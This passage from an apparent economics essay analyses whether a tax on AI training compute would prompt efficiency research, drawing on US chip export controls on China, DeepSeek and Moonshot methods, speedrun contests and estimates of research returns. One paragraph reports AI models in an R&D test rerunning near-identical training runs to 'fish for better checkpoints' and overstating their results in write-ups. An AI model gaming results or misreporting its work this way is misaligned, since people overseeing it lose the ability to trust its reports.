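*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* divides research spending into human labor, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. If a tax covers both kinds of compute, s is their combined share of spending. As AI systems replace people, s approaches 1, so the condition s < 1 − ε eventually fails for any ε above zero. Shrinking the experiments wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't make AI researchers cheaper to run.

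A training tax might not cover AI researchers at all, though. Running a finished model counts as use, even if the model spends its time inventing training methods. The wording of the law therefore matters more as automation advances. Suppose experiments make up 40% of research costs, while people and AI systems share the other 60%. With the same 50% tax and an ε of 0.5, the reward for efficiency research changes relative to its cost as follows:

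| What the tax covers | AI labor is 10% of research costs | AI labor is 60% of research costs |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs only | +22% | +22% |
| Final runs and experiments | +4% | +4% |
| Final runs, experiments and AI labor | none | −18% |

Adding AI labor to the tax makes a difference of four percentage points when people do most of the work and 22 points when AI systems do all of it. A tax that covers experiments but not AI labor would also encourage developers to have their models reason longer about which experiments to run.

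AI systems are not yet close to doing the whole job. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a post-training technique. Their results were compared with those of a recent human-invented method that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training so much that the figure fell to 15% after adjusting for time. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

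Both models also wasted compute by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described the repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Both models' write-ups also made the results look better than they were. Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training came closer to it but still fell short. Research done this way needs more experiments per useful result, and people to check it, so for now a tax on experiments would burden automated research more than good human research. However, this was one test of one technique, and models are improving quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' progress is getting harder to measure.

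AI systems do much better on tasks where success is easy to check. Anthropic has an internal test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the speedup rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours for a fourfold gain. But a charge per FLOP does not reward faster code. A better architecture would reduce the charge, but verifying one takes expensive training runs, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that AI will help less with that kind of work. Automation may therefore speed up work on faster code well before it speeds up the research that the tax is meant to encourage.

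The need to run experiments could also hold back AI researchers, however cheap their labor becomes. The most detailed outside look at this question is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Tadepalli, METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that the true share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more R&D compute, and the extra compute causes part of the acceleration. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling research labor speeds up progress by 46% if R&D compute stays the same, but by 100% if R&D compute also doubles. Tadepalli concludes that this is a reason to favor regulations that restrict R&D compute. Under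 Greenblatt's formula, a tax that cut R&D compute by 30% would slow software progress by about 15% if labor didn't change.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at frontier scale, but in some cases they can already extrapolate from very small ones, and they may get better at it.

Efficiency gains could eventually outweigh the tax on AI labor, since they also make AI researchers cheaper to run. If a new method halves the compute an AI researcher needs, the researcher costs 25% less than before, even with a 50% tax. Using a model that leaves out experimental compute, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that each doubling of cumulative research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient at such work, a return of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). If the return is below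 1, a tax on AI researchers would leave efficiency a roughly constant percentage behind its untaxed path in the long run. If the return is above 1 and AI can take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, the gap would keep widening, because each delayed improvement would also delay the ones that build on it.

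## What AI developers did when chips were scarce

Nobody has taxed training compute, but the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Chinese developers have had to pay more for compute, wait longer for it or do without. If scarcity makes researchers better at saving compute, the effect should have appeared in China first.

### Four years of chip controls

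The 2022 rules covered the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with the H800 for Chinese customers. It calculates about as fast as Nvidia's H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) recounts that Washington tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024, partly to close loopholes. A framework from January 2025 would also have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the next administration rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect.

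Early in 2026, new licensing let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 to China again. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, judged that this would ease the shortage in the short term. Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets those rentals by requiring a license to send advanced chips to data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licenses for shipments to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exception for many American buyers.

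The controls therefore raised the cost of compute by an amount that kept changing and nobody has measured. An analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief thinks they "impose a large differential cost" on Chinese AI even with smuggling. Without a measured price increase, economists can't calculate a research response (η) like those they estimated for energy. From the Chinese record, we can only learn which savings developers found and whether scarcity plausibly led to them.

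### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek, a laboratory backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released the best-known model of this period in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that training took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, which would cost $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That figure excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments.

The main saving in training FLOPs came from the mixture-of-experts design. In many of its layers, the model scores a large set of small subnetworks, called experts, for each token and uses only the eight with the highest scores, plus one that handles every token. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, pretraining took about

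6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If DeepSeek-V3 had used all its parameters for every token, training it would have taken 18 times as much compute. The model would probably also have been more capable, so the saving at equal capability is smaller. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to DeepSeek-V3 and predicted 2.5 million chip hours, which makes the reported figure believable.

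Experts save time only if the tokens spread evenly among them, since otherwise some chips sit idle while others are overloaded. Developers used to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty made the model worse. DeepSeek instead lowers the scores of experts that received too many tokens after each training step and raises the scores of those that received too few.

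While a language model generates text, it stores data about every earlier token, and DeepSeek-V3 saves memory by compressing that data. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) reports that the compressed data takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek also did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. This doesn't change the number of operations, but it halves the memory the numbers occupy and roughly doubles the chip's top speed.

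Later models added sparse attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the work. In some layers, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) merges neighboring tokens into single entries and compares each new token only with the most relevant entries. Other layers merge more tokens into each entry but compare each new token with every entry. With a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the FLOPs per token that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed. This saving is in running the model, and it is much smaller for the shorter texts that make up most pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) develops the approach further, mainly to make AI agents cheaper to deploy.

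A tax per FLOP would reward the mixture-of-experts design and, when developers train on long texts, sparse attention. It would not reward compressed memory or 8-bit arithmetic, although both are valuable to a company short of chips.

### Moonshot's optimizer

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, reduced the compute it needed for training by changing the optimizer. The usual optimizer, AdamW, sets the size of each parameter's adjustment from that parameter's recent gradients. Muon, a newer optimizer, adjusts a whole matrix of parameters together and evens out the adjustment so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. Moonshot reported in 2025 that Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's training FLOPs to reach the same loss. It trained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, and DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4.

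Moonshot says Kimi K3 gets about 2.5 times as much as its predecessor from the same compute, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. Moonshot's president said at Davos in 2026 that the company knew it could not simply scale up compute, so it turned to fundamental research. No developer has made a more direct statement of induced innovation. But a 2.5-fold gain is unremarkable if the two models are about a year apart, since estimates of the normal yearly gain range from 1.6-fold to tenfold or more.

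### Whether scarcity led to the savings

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that laboratories in rival countries are working around hardware limits, citing DeepSeek as its example. The argument is less convincing because most of DeepSeek's methods build on work that predates the controls or came from people not subject to them.

| Method | What it mainly saves | Earlier work |
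|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Training FLOPs | Google, 2017 and 2021 |
| Compressed attention | Memory when the model runs | Google's multi-query attention, 2019 |
| 8-bit training | Time and memory | Nvidia and other chip companies, 2022 |
| Sparse attention | FLOPs on long texts | Longformer, 2020 |
| Muon | Training FLOPs | A public speed contest, 2024 |

DeepSeek improved on several of these ideas and was the first to show that 8-bit training works for an extremely large model. Scarcity may also have led Chinese companies to adopt old ideas sooner, which Hicks would have counted as a response to price. But American developers with far more chips also use mixture-of-experts models, so the ordinary cost of compute was evidently enough reason to adopt them.

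The best evidence that scarcity mattered concerns the data links between chips. Zhao and colleagues explain that the H800's links carry 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the unrestricted version. This is a serious handicap for a mixture-of-experts model, which constantly sends tokens from one chip to another. DeepSeek therefore limited how many machines could hold the experts for any one token, and wrote software that sends data while the chips are calculating. Both changes saved bandwidth, which export controls had made scarce, as the theory of induced innovation predicts. A tax per FLOP would not have rewarded this work, because the work left the FLOP count unchanged.

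Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a wider pattern in scientific publications and found that China's relative emphasis on compute efficiency rose after the 2022 controls. The fields that grew were more efficient ways of adapting finished models, faster inference, compression, and AI on small devices. These mostly reduce the compute needed to use a model, and none directly reduces the FLOPs needed to pretrain one. The measure is also relative, like Popp's patent shares.

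Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese developers copied public code for language models more often around major US policy events. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for those associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. This suggests developers responded partly by adopting existing software.

They describe these results as associations, and other causes are plausible. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the first controls and changed what AI researchers everywhere worked on. Chinese companies were also short of money. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, the China analyst Kyle Chan blamed the companies' lack of compute on both export controls and limited capital. A company with little capital has good reason to economize on compute even without export controls.

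### Whether Chinese models need less compute

Nobody has published a systematic comparison of Chinese and American models matched by date and capability. The easiest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released five months earlier. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training DeepSeek-V3 took about 250 billion FLOPs per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the Llama model. Both developers used around 15 trillion tokens, so DeepSeek used about a tenth of the compute to train a model that beat Llama on most of its benchmarks.

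Five months of normal progress would account for a factor of 1.6 if compute requirements fall threefold a year, or 2.6 if they fall tenfold. That leaves a four- to sixfold difference. Much of it probably comes from Meta's decision to use every parameter for every token, which was unusual by then among the largest models. American developers also differ widely in training compute, with a fivefold gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4.

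In July 2024, almost two years after the export controls began, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought Chinese laboratories were less efficient than the best foreign ones. He told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that they probably needed about four times as much compute for the same result. He attributed half of that gap to model design and training, and half to data.

DeepSeek's later record is better evidence of unusual efficiency. The larger V4 model uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is three times the compute used for V3. Frontier training runs would have grown roughly tenfold over the same period at their usual rate. Yet DeepSeek estimates that V4 trails the leading models in reasoning by only three to six months.

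Catching up takes less compute than leading, though. MIRI estimates that the compute needed to catch up falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year, so a company six months behind would need only a quarter to an eighth of the leader's compute, even if its researchers were no better than anyone else's. These FLOP counts also exclude reinforcement learning, and they depend on what companies disclose. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that the controls may have made Chinese owners of large computing clusters more secretive, especially if they used smuggled chips.

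Distillation from American models, whose training someone else paid for, could explain another part of the gap. Late in 2026, Z.ai missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a source who attributed the delay partly to better American safeguards against distillation. That suggests Z.ai relied on distillation to some degree, but no public data show how much Z.ai or its Chinese rivals gained from it.

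DeepSeek also distills its own models. It trained V3 partly on the output of a reasoning model from its R1 series, and V3's published cost does not appear to include training that reasoning model.

### When efficiency was not enough

People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. This forecast comes from anonymous sources, and it covers the period right after a loss, when developers have had little time to find new methods. Still, it suggests that Moonshot, which has as much experience of saving compute as almost any company, does not expect better methods to make up for a large cut.

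The Business Times reports that while GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, an update of a 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. But Z.ai had not given up on the larger GLM-5.5, which the new rule could delay until 2027.

Liang said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and had never been money.

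### Contests that reward only efficiency

Volunteers competing to train small models quickly provide a different kind of evidence. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024, they use eight H100s to reach a loss below 3.28 on a fixed set of web text as fast as possible. *Aster* (2026) gives the starting time as 45 minutes. By October 2026 the record was 39.9 seconds, and *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reports cutting it to 6.7 seconds, a 400-fold improvement on the starting time in under two and a half years.

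A 400-fold gain in speed does not mean a 400-fold reduction in FLOPs, because many records came from faster code. Aster, an AI system for research, cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by improving how the program moves data through memory and avoiding some repeated calculations. A newer version of a standard software library once saved four seconds on its own.

A similar contest for models that make predictions from tables gives a rough idea of how much of a speedup comes from using fewer FLOPs and how much from doing them faster. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* reports that training time fell from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, an 81-fold speedup, with 22 times fewer training datasets. If each dataset took as many FLOPs as before, total FLOPs fell 22-fold, and the remaining factor of 3.7 came from doing them faster.

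The NanoGPT contest also shows how unevenly discoveries arrive. After January 2025, contestants needed dozens of records, most saving less than 5%, to cut training time from 214 seconds to 67.6. Two more records then made training ten times as fast. Just before those two, an observer could easily have concluded that contestants were running out of ideas, as energy inventors seem to have run out in the late 1970s.

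Brunborg's method uses processors that had been mostly idle to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common next tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some passages that appear only a few times in that text, the loss falls from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2. Table lookups take almost no floating-point operations, so a tax per FLOP would strongly favor such methods.

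It is less clear how much they would help a frontier model. The contest measures only how well a model predicts web text, and a table of familiar phrases can improve that without improving the model's reasoning. Large models also see far more text and learn more of these phrases during training. The idea still has some use at scale. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash includes a component called Engram, which looks up stored information about short sequences of tokens.

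Muon is the contest's best-known success. It appeared there in 2024, and within about a year Moonshot was using it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Its advantage at scale is disputed. Stanford researchers who carefully tuned each optimizer they compared found that methods like Muon were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, a much smaller saving than Moonshot reported.

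These contests are good evidence that people who focus on efficiency can improve it a lot, but they are weak evidence about a tax, for two reasons. The contestants started from a simple recipe that left out many known improvements, while a frontier developer starts from one that its staff have spent years improving. The contestants also took part mostly for interest and reputation.

### How a shortage differs from a tax

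A chip quota and a compute tax can create the same incentive to save compute, even though a taxed developer can always pay the tax and train the larger model, while a developer under a quota cannot buy more chips at any price. Suppose again that compute costs $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, an untaxed run costs $100 million and the demand elasticity (ε) is 0.5. A 50% tax reduces the compute used in the run by 18%. If a quota imposed the same reduction, the last 10¹⁸ FLOP would be worth $1.50 to the developer under either policy, and a 1% efficiency gain would be worth about $1.2 million.

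Under the tax, however, the developer pays $41 million to the government on top of $82 million for compute. Under the quota, it pays only the $82 million and can spend the other $41 million on researchers, unless chip sellers or smugglers raise their prices enough to take it. A quota may therefore produce more efficiency research than a tax that cuts compute by the same amount.

Developers also use efficiency gains differently under a quota than under a tax. If a new method raises efficiency by 20%, a developer under the quota still uses all the compute it is allowed, so its effective compute rises by the full 20%. The taxed developer cuts its compute by about 9%, so its effective compute rises by only 10%. Chinese companies under export controls may therefore have put more of their efficiency gains into capability than taxed companies would.

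The controls also restrict chips, not FLOPs, so companies benefit from anything that gets more work out of a chip. They apply mainly to companies that were behind the frontier and could learn from rivals with plenty of compute, through published papers, open models and distillation. A tax on every developer would also apply to the leaders, who have no one ahead of them to learn from.

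## How much efficiency a tax could add and what happens to the taxed quantity

A compute tax would be self-defeating if the research it prompted lowered the cost of capability by more than the tax had raised it. No published study has estimated whether that would happen. The new estimate in this section combines numbers from different fields, so it can show the rough size of the effect but not forecast it.

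### The break-even condition

A developer's demand for effective compute depends on its price, q/A, where q is the price of a FLOP including the tax and A is algorithmic efficiency. A 50% tax (t = 0.5) multiplies this price by 1.5. If efficiency is then 50% higher than it would have been without the tax, the two effects cancel and the developer buys as much effective compute as it would have bought untaxed. For any demand elasticity (ε) above zero, it buys more only if the tax raises efficiency by a factor greater than 1 + t. The elasticity affects only how much effective compute the developer loses if efficiency rises by less than that.

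The required gain is 50%, larger than the 43% in the earlier example, where a tax cut training compute by 30% and compute then stayed at that level. A developer whose ε is below 1 uses part of any efficiency gain to cut its compute further, so it needs a larger gain to get back to its untaxed effective compute.

The size of the actual gain depends on two numbers. The research response, η, determines how much research the tax adds, and the returns to research, r, determine how much efficiency that research adds. In the long run,

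ln(efficiency gain factor) ≈ r × η × ln(1 + t)

The gain exceeds 1 + t only if r × η is greater than 1. This condition doesn't depend on the tax rate, so if r and η are constant, a small tax backfires only if a large one would too.

The energy studies best support an η of 0.35 to 0.5, and the early version of Popp's study gives about 0.6. For the tax to backfire, r would have to exceed 1.7 if η is 0.6, or 2.9 if η is 0.35.

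### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists often describe research with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, a gain that developers can make only once.

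If research effort rises by 1% and stays there, efficiency grows faster at first. But the easy discoveries run out sooner, and growth gradually returns to its old rate. From then on, efficiency stays r percent higher than it would have been, where r = λ/β.

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* does this and gets 1, because it estimates that efficiency, research staff and experimental compute all grow about threefold a year.

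The higher estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by the number of published papers. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate is highest for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21, while the intervals for the other two fields extend well below 1.

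Papers are a poor measure of research effort. Language models use many ideas from computer vision, for example, but a count of language papers leaves out the work that produced those ideas. The average estimate of λ across the three fields is 1.40, which would mean that doubling research effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic when they discuss earlier studies, but they hope the ratio λ/β is more reliable than λ or β alone.

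Their second method used OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. If compute has two thirds of the weight and efficiency tripled each year, r is about 0.96. This method has the opposite flaw, since it leaves out research by universities and other companies that OpenAI learned from. Ho and Whitfill think this outside research grew more slowly, in which case the true r would be higher.

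Estimates of r for other kinds of software are similar but very uncertain. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) found the best data in computer chess, where the estimate is 0.825 and not significantly different from 1. For linear programming, an optimization method used in logistics and planning, the 90% interval runs from 0.245 to 3.095. According to the same paper, dividing one growth rate by another can give an answer wrong by a factor of three or more.

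An r of about 1 is a sensible starting point, and anything from 0.8 to 1.9 is defensible. For a 50% tax, the long-run gains in efficiency are:

| Research response, η | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 12% | 15% | 19% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 22% | 28% | 47% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 28% | 34% | 59% |

Only the bottom right figure exceeds the 50% needed to cancel the tax. It uses the highest estimate of r and a value of η that Popp's published article later replaced with a lower one.

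These gains take time, though probably less than in energy. Under Jones's formula, a rise in research effort produces half of its eventual gain in about seven months if efficiency normally triples each year and β is about 1. Getting the additional research started could take longer. At Popp's slow rate of adjustment, η is about 0.15 after three years. Even if all the resulting research had produced its full gain by then, efficiency would be only 6% higher at an r of 1. If developers adjusted four times as fast, it would be 14% higher.

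### Why the gain is probably smaller

The table treats η as fixed, but the incentive a tax creates to look for savings weakens as developers find them. The reward for efficiency research rises and falls with the compute bill, which is proportional to (q/A)^(1 − ε). If ε is below 1, the tax raises the bill, and efficiency gains then lower it. If efficiency rose by the full 50%, the bill would return to its untaxed level. The developer would then have no more reason to do efficiency research than it had without the tax, so it would not sustain the research that the 50% gain depends on.

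Efficiency therefore settles short of break-even. If η measures the response before efficiency has changed, the exponent on 1 + t is rη ÷ (1 + rη) instead of rη. With an r of 1 and an η of 0.5, the gain falls from 22% to 14%. The 59% in the corner of the table falls to 24%. The energy studies followed inventors for years after prices changed, so their estimates may already include some of this weakening, and the true gain probably lies between the two figures. A tax could still push efficiency past break-even if it led developers to notice easy savings they had overlooked, but companies that spend billions on compute have probably not overlooked many.

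Estimates of r may also be too high for a world with a tax, because they come from years when training runs were growing quickly. Chan and colleagues point out that some methods help only at large scale, so part of the apparent return to research depended on more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that pretraining efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort tripled each year, r would be 0.83 for large runs and 0.37 for small ones.

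The same paper describes an extreme case in which effective compute equals min(A, C) × C. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches C, after which effective compute is C². Past that point, a tax that cut compute by 18% would reduce effective compute by 33%, and no amount of efficiency research could make up the difference. The closer the real relationship is to this case, the less induced efficiency helps a taxed developer, though nobody thinks it is this extreme.

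A tax that covers experiments weakens the effect further. It might not increase efficiency research at all, because compute makes up a large share (s) of research costs. Even if developers did hire more researchers, efficiency would rise less if they kept experimental compute the same. Ho and Whitfill calculate that fixed experimental compute would cut r to about a third of its value, which brings all their estimates of r below 1. An r of 1.2 to 1.9 would become 0.4 to 0.63, and with an η of 0.35 to 0.6, a 50% tax would then raise efficiency by 6% to 17%.

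Automating research is the best reason to expect a larger gain. Suppose each 1% improvement in efficiency also increases research effort by 0.25%, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. Each discovery then speeds up later ones. With r = 1 and η = 0.5, the gain rises from 22% to 31%, or from 14% to 18% if the incentive weakens as efficiency improves.

Once the weakening incentive is included, efficiency gains can fully offset the tax only if AI research becomes a loop that accelerates without more chips or people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that this would require research effort to rise by about 15% for each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index. Recent experience suggests 9% at most, though the paper predicts that the figure will rise. If the loop became self-sustaining, there would be no stable long-run gain, because even a small lead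 or delay could keep growing.

A 50% tax that exempts experiments would plausibly raise efficiency by 10% to 20% over several years. A tax that covers experiments would probably raise it by less, and might lower it.

If the efficiency gain is 15% and ε is 0.5, a taxed developer has 12% less effective compute than it would without the tax, compared with 18% less if efficiency had not responded. Induced research would therefore undo about a third of the tax's effect. That is a real drawback for anyone who wants the tax to slow AI, but it is well short of cancelling that effect.

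### A tax compared with falling hardware prices

Ordinary hardware improvements offset a tax on compute spending faster than the research it induces does. If performance per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year, the rate Barnett used, compute with a 50% tax falls to its original untaxed price in a year and a half. At the newer figure of 49% a year, this takes about a year. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66% for the yearly gain, so the time could range from 10 to 16 months.

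After that year, the developer still pays 50% more than it would have without the tax, which in effect delays the fall in compute prices by a year.

But prices don't fall smoothly. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024. At that rate, offsetting the tax would have taken seven years. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures are based on chips' theoretical peak performance and purchase price, so the price of a FLOP in an actual training run may move differently.

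Compute can also get more expensive. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* reports that the price of renting an Nvidia H100 for a year rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to growing demand for AI models and to developers' new funding. For renters, this was like a 38% tax imposed within five months. But the boom that raised the price also made better models more valuable, so the rise isn't a clean test of induced innovation.

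A fixed charge per FLOP doesn't shrink as hardware gets cheaper. If the price of 10¹⁸ FLOP starts at $1 and follows the 49% trend, a 50-cent charge soon outgrows a 50% tax on spending:

| Years after the tax begins | Untaxed price | With 50% tax on spending | With 50-cent charge | Charge as a share of the untaxed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $1.50 | $1.50 | 50% |
| 1 | $0.67 | $1.01 | $1.17 | 75% |
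| 2 | $0.45 | $0.68 | $0.95 | 111% |
| 3 | $0.30 | $0.45 | $0.80 | 165% |
| 5 | $0.14 | $0.20 | $0.64 | 367% |

With the charge, the price can't fall below 50 cents, however good the chips become. After five years, a developer pays more than three times as much for compute as it would under the tax on spending, so it has a much stronger reason to save FLOPs. At an r × η of 0.5, a tax of 367% would eventually make algorithms 2.2 times as efficient as they would be without it, but they would need to be 4.7 times as efficient to offset the tax. A charge that becomes more burdensome each year can therefore make algorithms much more efficient and still reduce effective compute more than a tax on spending does.

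If training compute grows fivefold and algorithmic efficiency threefold each year, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. At that pace, an 18% cut sets a developer back by about four weeks, and a 12% cut by less than three. The size of a 50% tax relative to this growth is therefore a stronger reason to doubt its effectiveness than the research it might induce.

### Whether efficiency shrinks the tax base

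Gordon and Patel warned that the base of a training tax would shrink as training became more efficient. Whether it does depends on ε. A developer's physical compute is

C, proportional to q^(−ε) × A^(ε − 1)

If ε is 0.5 and efficiency doubles, the developer uses 29% fewer FLOPs. If ε is 1.5, it uses 41% more. If ε is 1, its compute use stays the same and all of the gain goes into capability.

The reward for saving compute has the same dividing line, so a tax that stimulates efficiency research also shrinks its own base.

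The Jevons paradox is named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because cheap steam power was worth using in many more places. Economists now measure this rebound as the share of the expected saving that extra use cancels out. If engines become 10% more efficient and people run them 3% more, the rebound is about 30%. Jevons described a rebound of more than 100%. In the formula above, the rebound is ε expressed as a percentage.

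Most modern estimates of the rebound for energy are below 100%. In a 2007 review for the UK Energy Research Centre, Steve Sorrell concluded that the direct rebound for household heating, cooling and driving in rich countries is usually under 30%. The rebound is larger for the economy as a whole, because cheaper energy services also lead to more production and people spend the money they save on other things that use energy. In a 2021 review, Paul Brockway and colleagues concluded that these wider effects may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings.

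Efficiency gains could cause a larger rebound in training compute than in household energy use. A family with a more efficient boiler stops adding heat once the house is comfortable, but a developer has no similar point at which it stops wanting a better model. The developer is limited by its budget, which can grow if a better model brings in enough revenue or investment.

The history of AI looks like a large rebound, because training compute grew fivefold a year while algorithms were improving quickly. The price of a FLOP fell by about 30% a year and algorithmic efficiency tripled, so the price of effective compute fell about 4.3-fold a year. If this fall caused all of the 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, ε would be about 1.9, well above the dividing line.

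But demand for AI would have grown even at a constant price. ChatGPT attracted hundreds of millions of users, investors supplied tens of billions of dollars, and developers learned that larger models were worth building. If ε were 0.5, the falling price would explain a doubling of effective compute each year, and these other changes would have to explain a further sevenfold increase. An increase that large is not implausible, since spending on training runs grew 3.5-fold a year. The historical trend is consistent with ε above or below 1, so we can't tell from it whether efficiency enlarges the base.

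The trend does show that the base could grow quickly even if efficiency gains were reducing it. With an ε of 0.5, a 15% efficiency gain leaves the base 7% smaller than it would otherwise be. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that growth offsets the reduction in about two weeks.

This growth may not last. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. At that rate, training runs can keep growing fivefold a year only by using a larger share of the world's chips or running for longer. Once growth slows, efficiency gains will matter more to the tax authority.

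### Revenue and the link between FLOPs and capability

A government can lose revenue from the tax, and it can also lose the ability to judge a model's capability from its FLOP count. Efficiency gains always weaken the link between FLOPs and capability, but they reduce revenue only when ε is below 1. If efficiency doubles and the tax per FLOP stays the same, the results are:

| Demand elasticity, ε | Change in FLOPs and revenue | Change in effective compute | Change in tax per unit of effective compute |
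|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −29% | +41% | −50% |
| 1 | none | +100% | −50% |
| 1.5 | +41% | +183% | −50% |

In the last row, the tax raises more money than before, while developers train far more capable models and pay half as much per unit of effective compute. Rising revenue is therefore not evidence that the tax is restraining developers.

The loss of the link between compute and capability is also a problem for monitoring. Barnett notes that if dangerous capabilities require less and less compute, governments may be unable to monitor all the computers that could produce them. If the compute required falls threefold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years. FLOPs will still help indicate capability at any given time, because developers with similar methods get better models by using more of them. Bengio and colleagues confirm that more compute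 in initial training continues to improve capabilities. But a given number of FLOPs will correspond to a more capable model each year.

A tax would speed up this drift only slightly. An efficiency gain of 15% equals about six weeks of progress at the threefold annual rate. At 50 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the tax on a 10²⁶ FLOP run is $50 million. Four years of ordinary progress would reduce the tax on an equally capable model to about $620,000, and the 15% gain from the tax would lower it by a further $80,000.

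## Whether induced efficiency would raise the risk

A 50% tax that made algorithms 15% more efficient would still leave the developers that pay it with less effective compute than they would have had without the tax. Developers that don't pay it would lose nothing, and they would gain from any new method they could copy. The research that a tax prompts could therefore be too weak to offset the leaders' losses and still help others catch up.

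### Who gains from a better method

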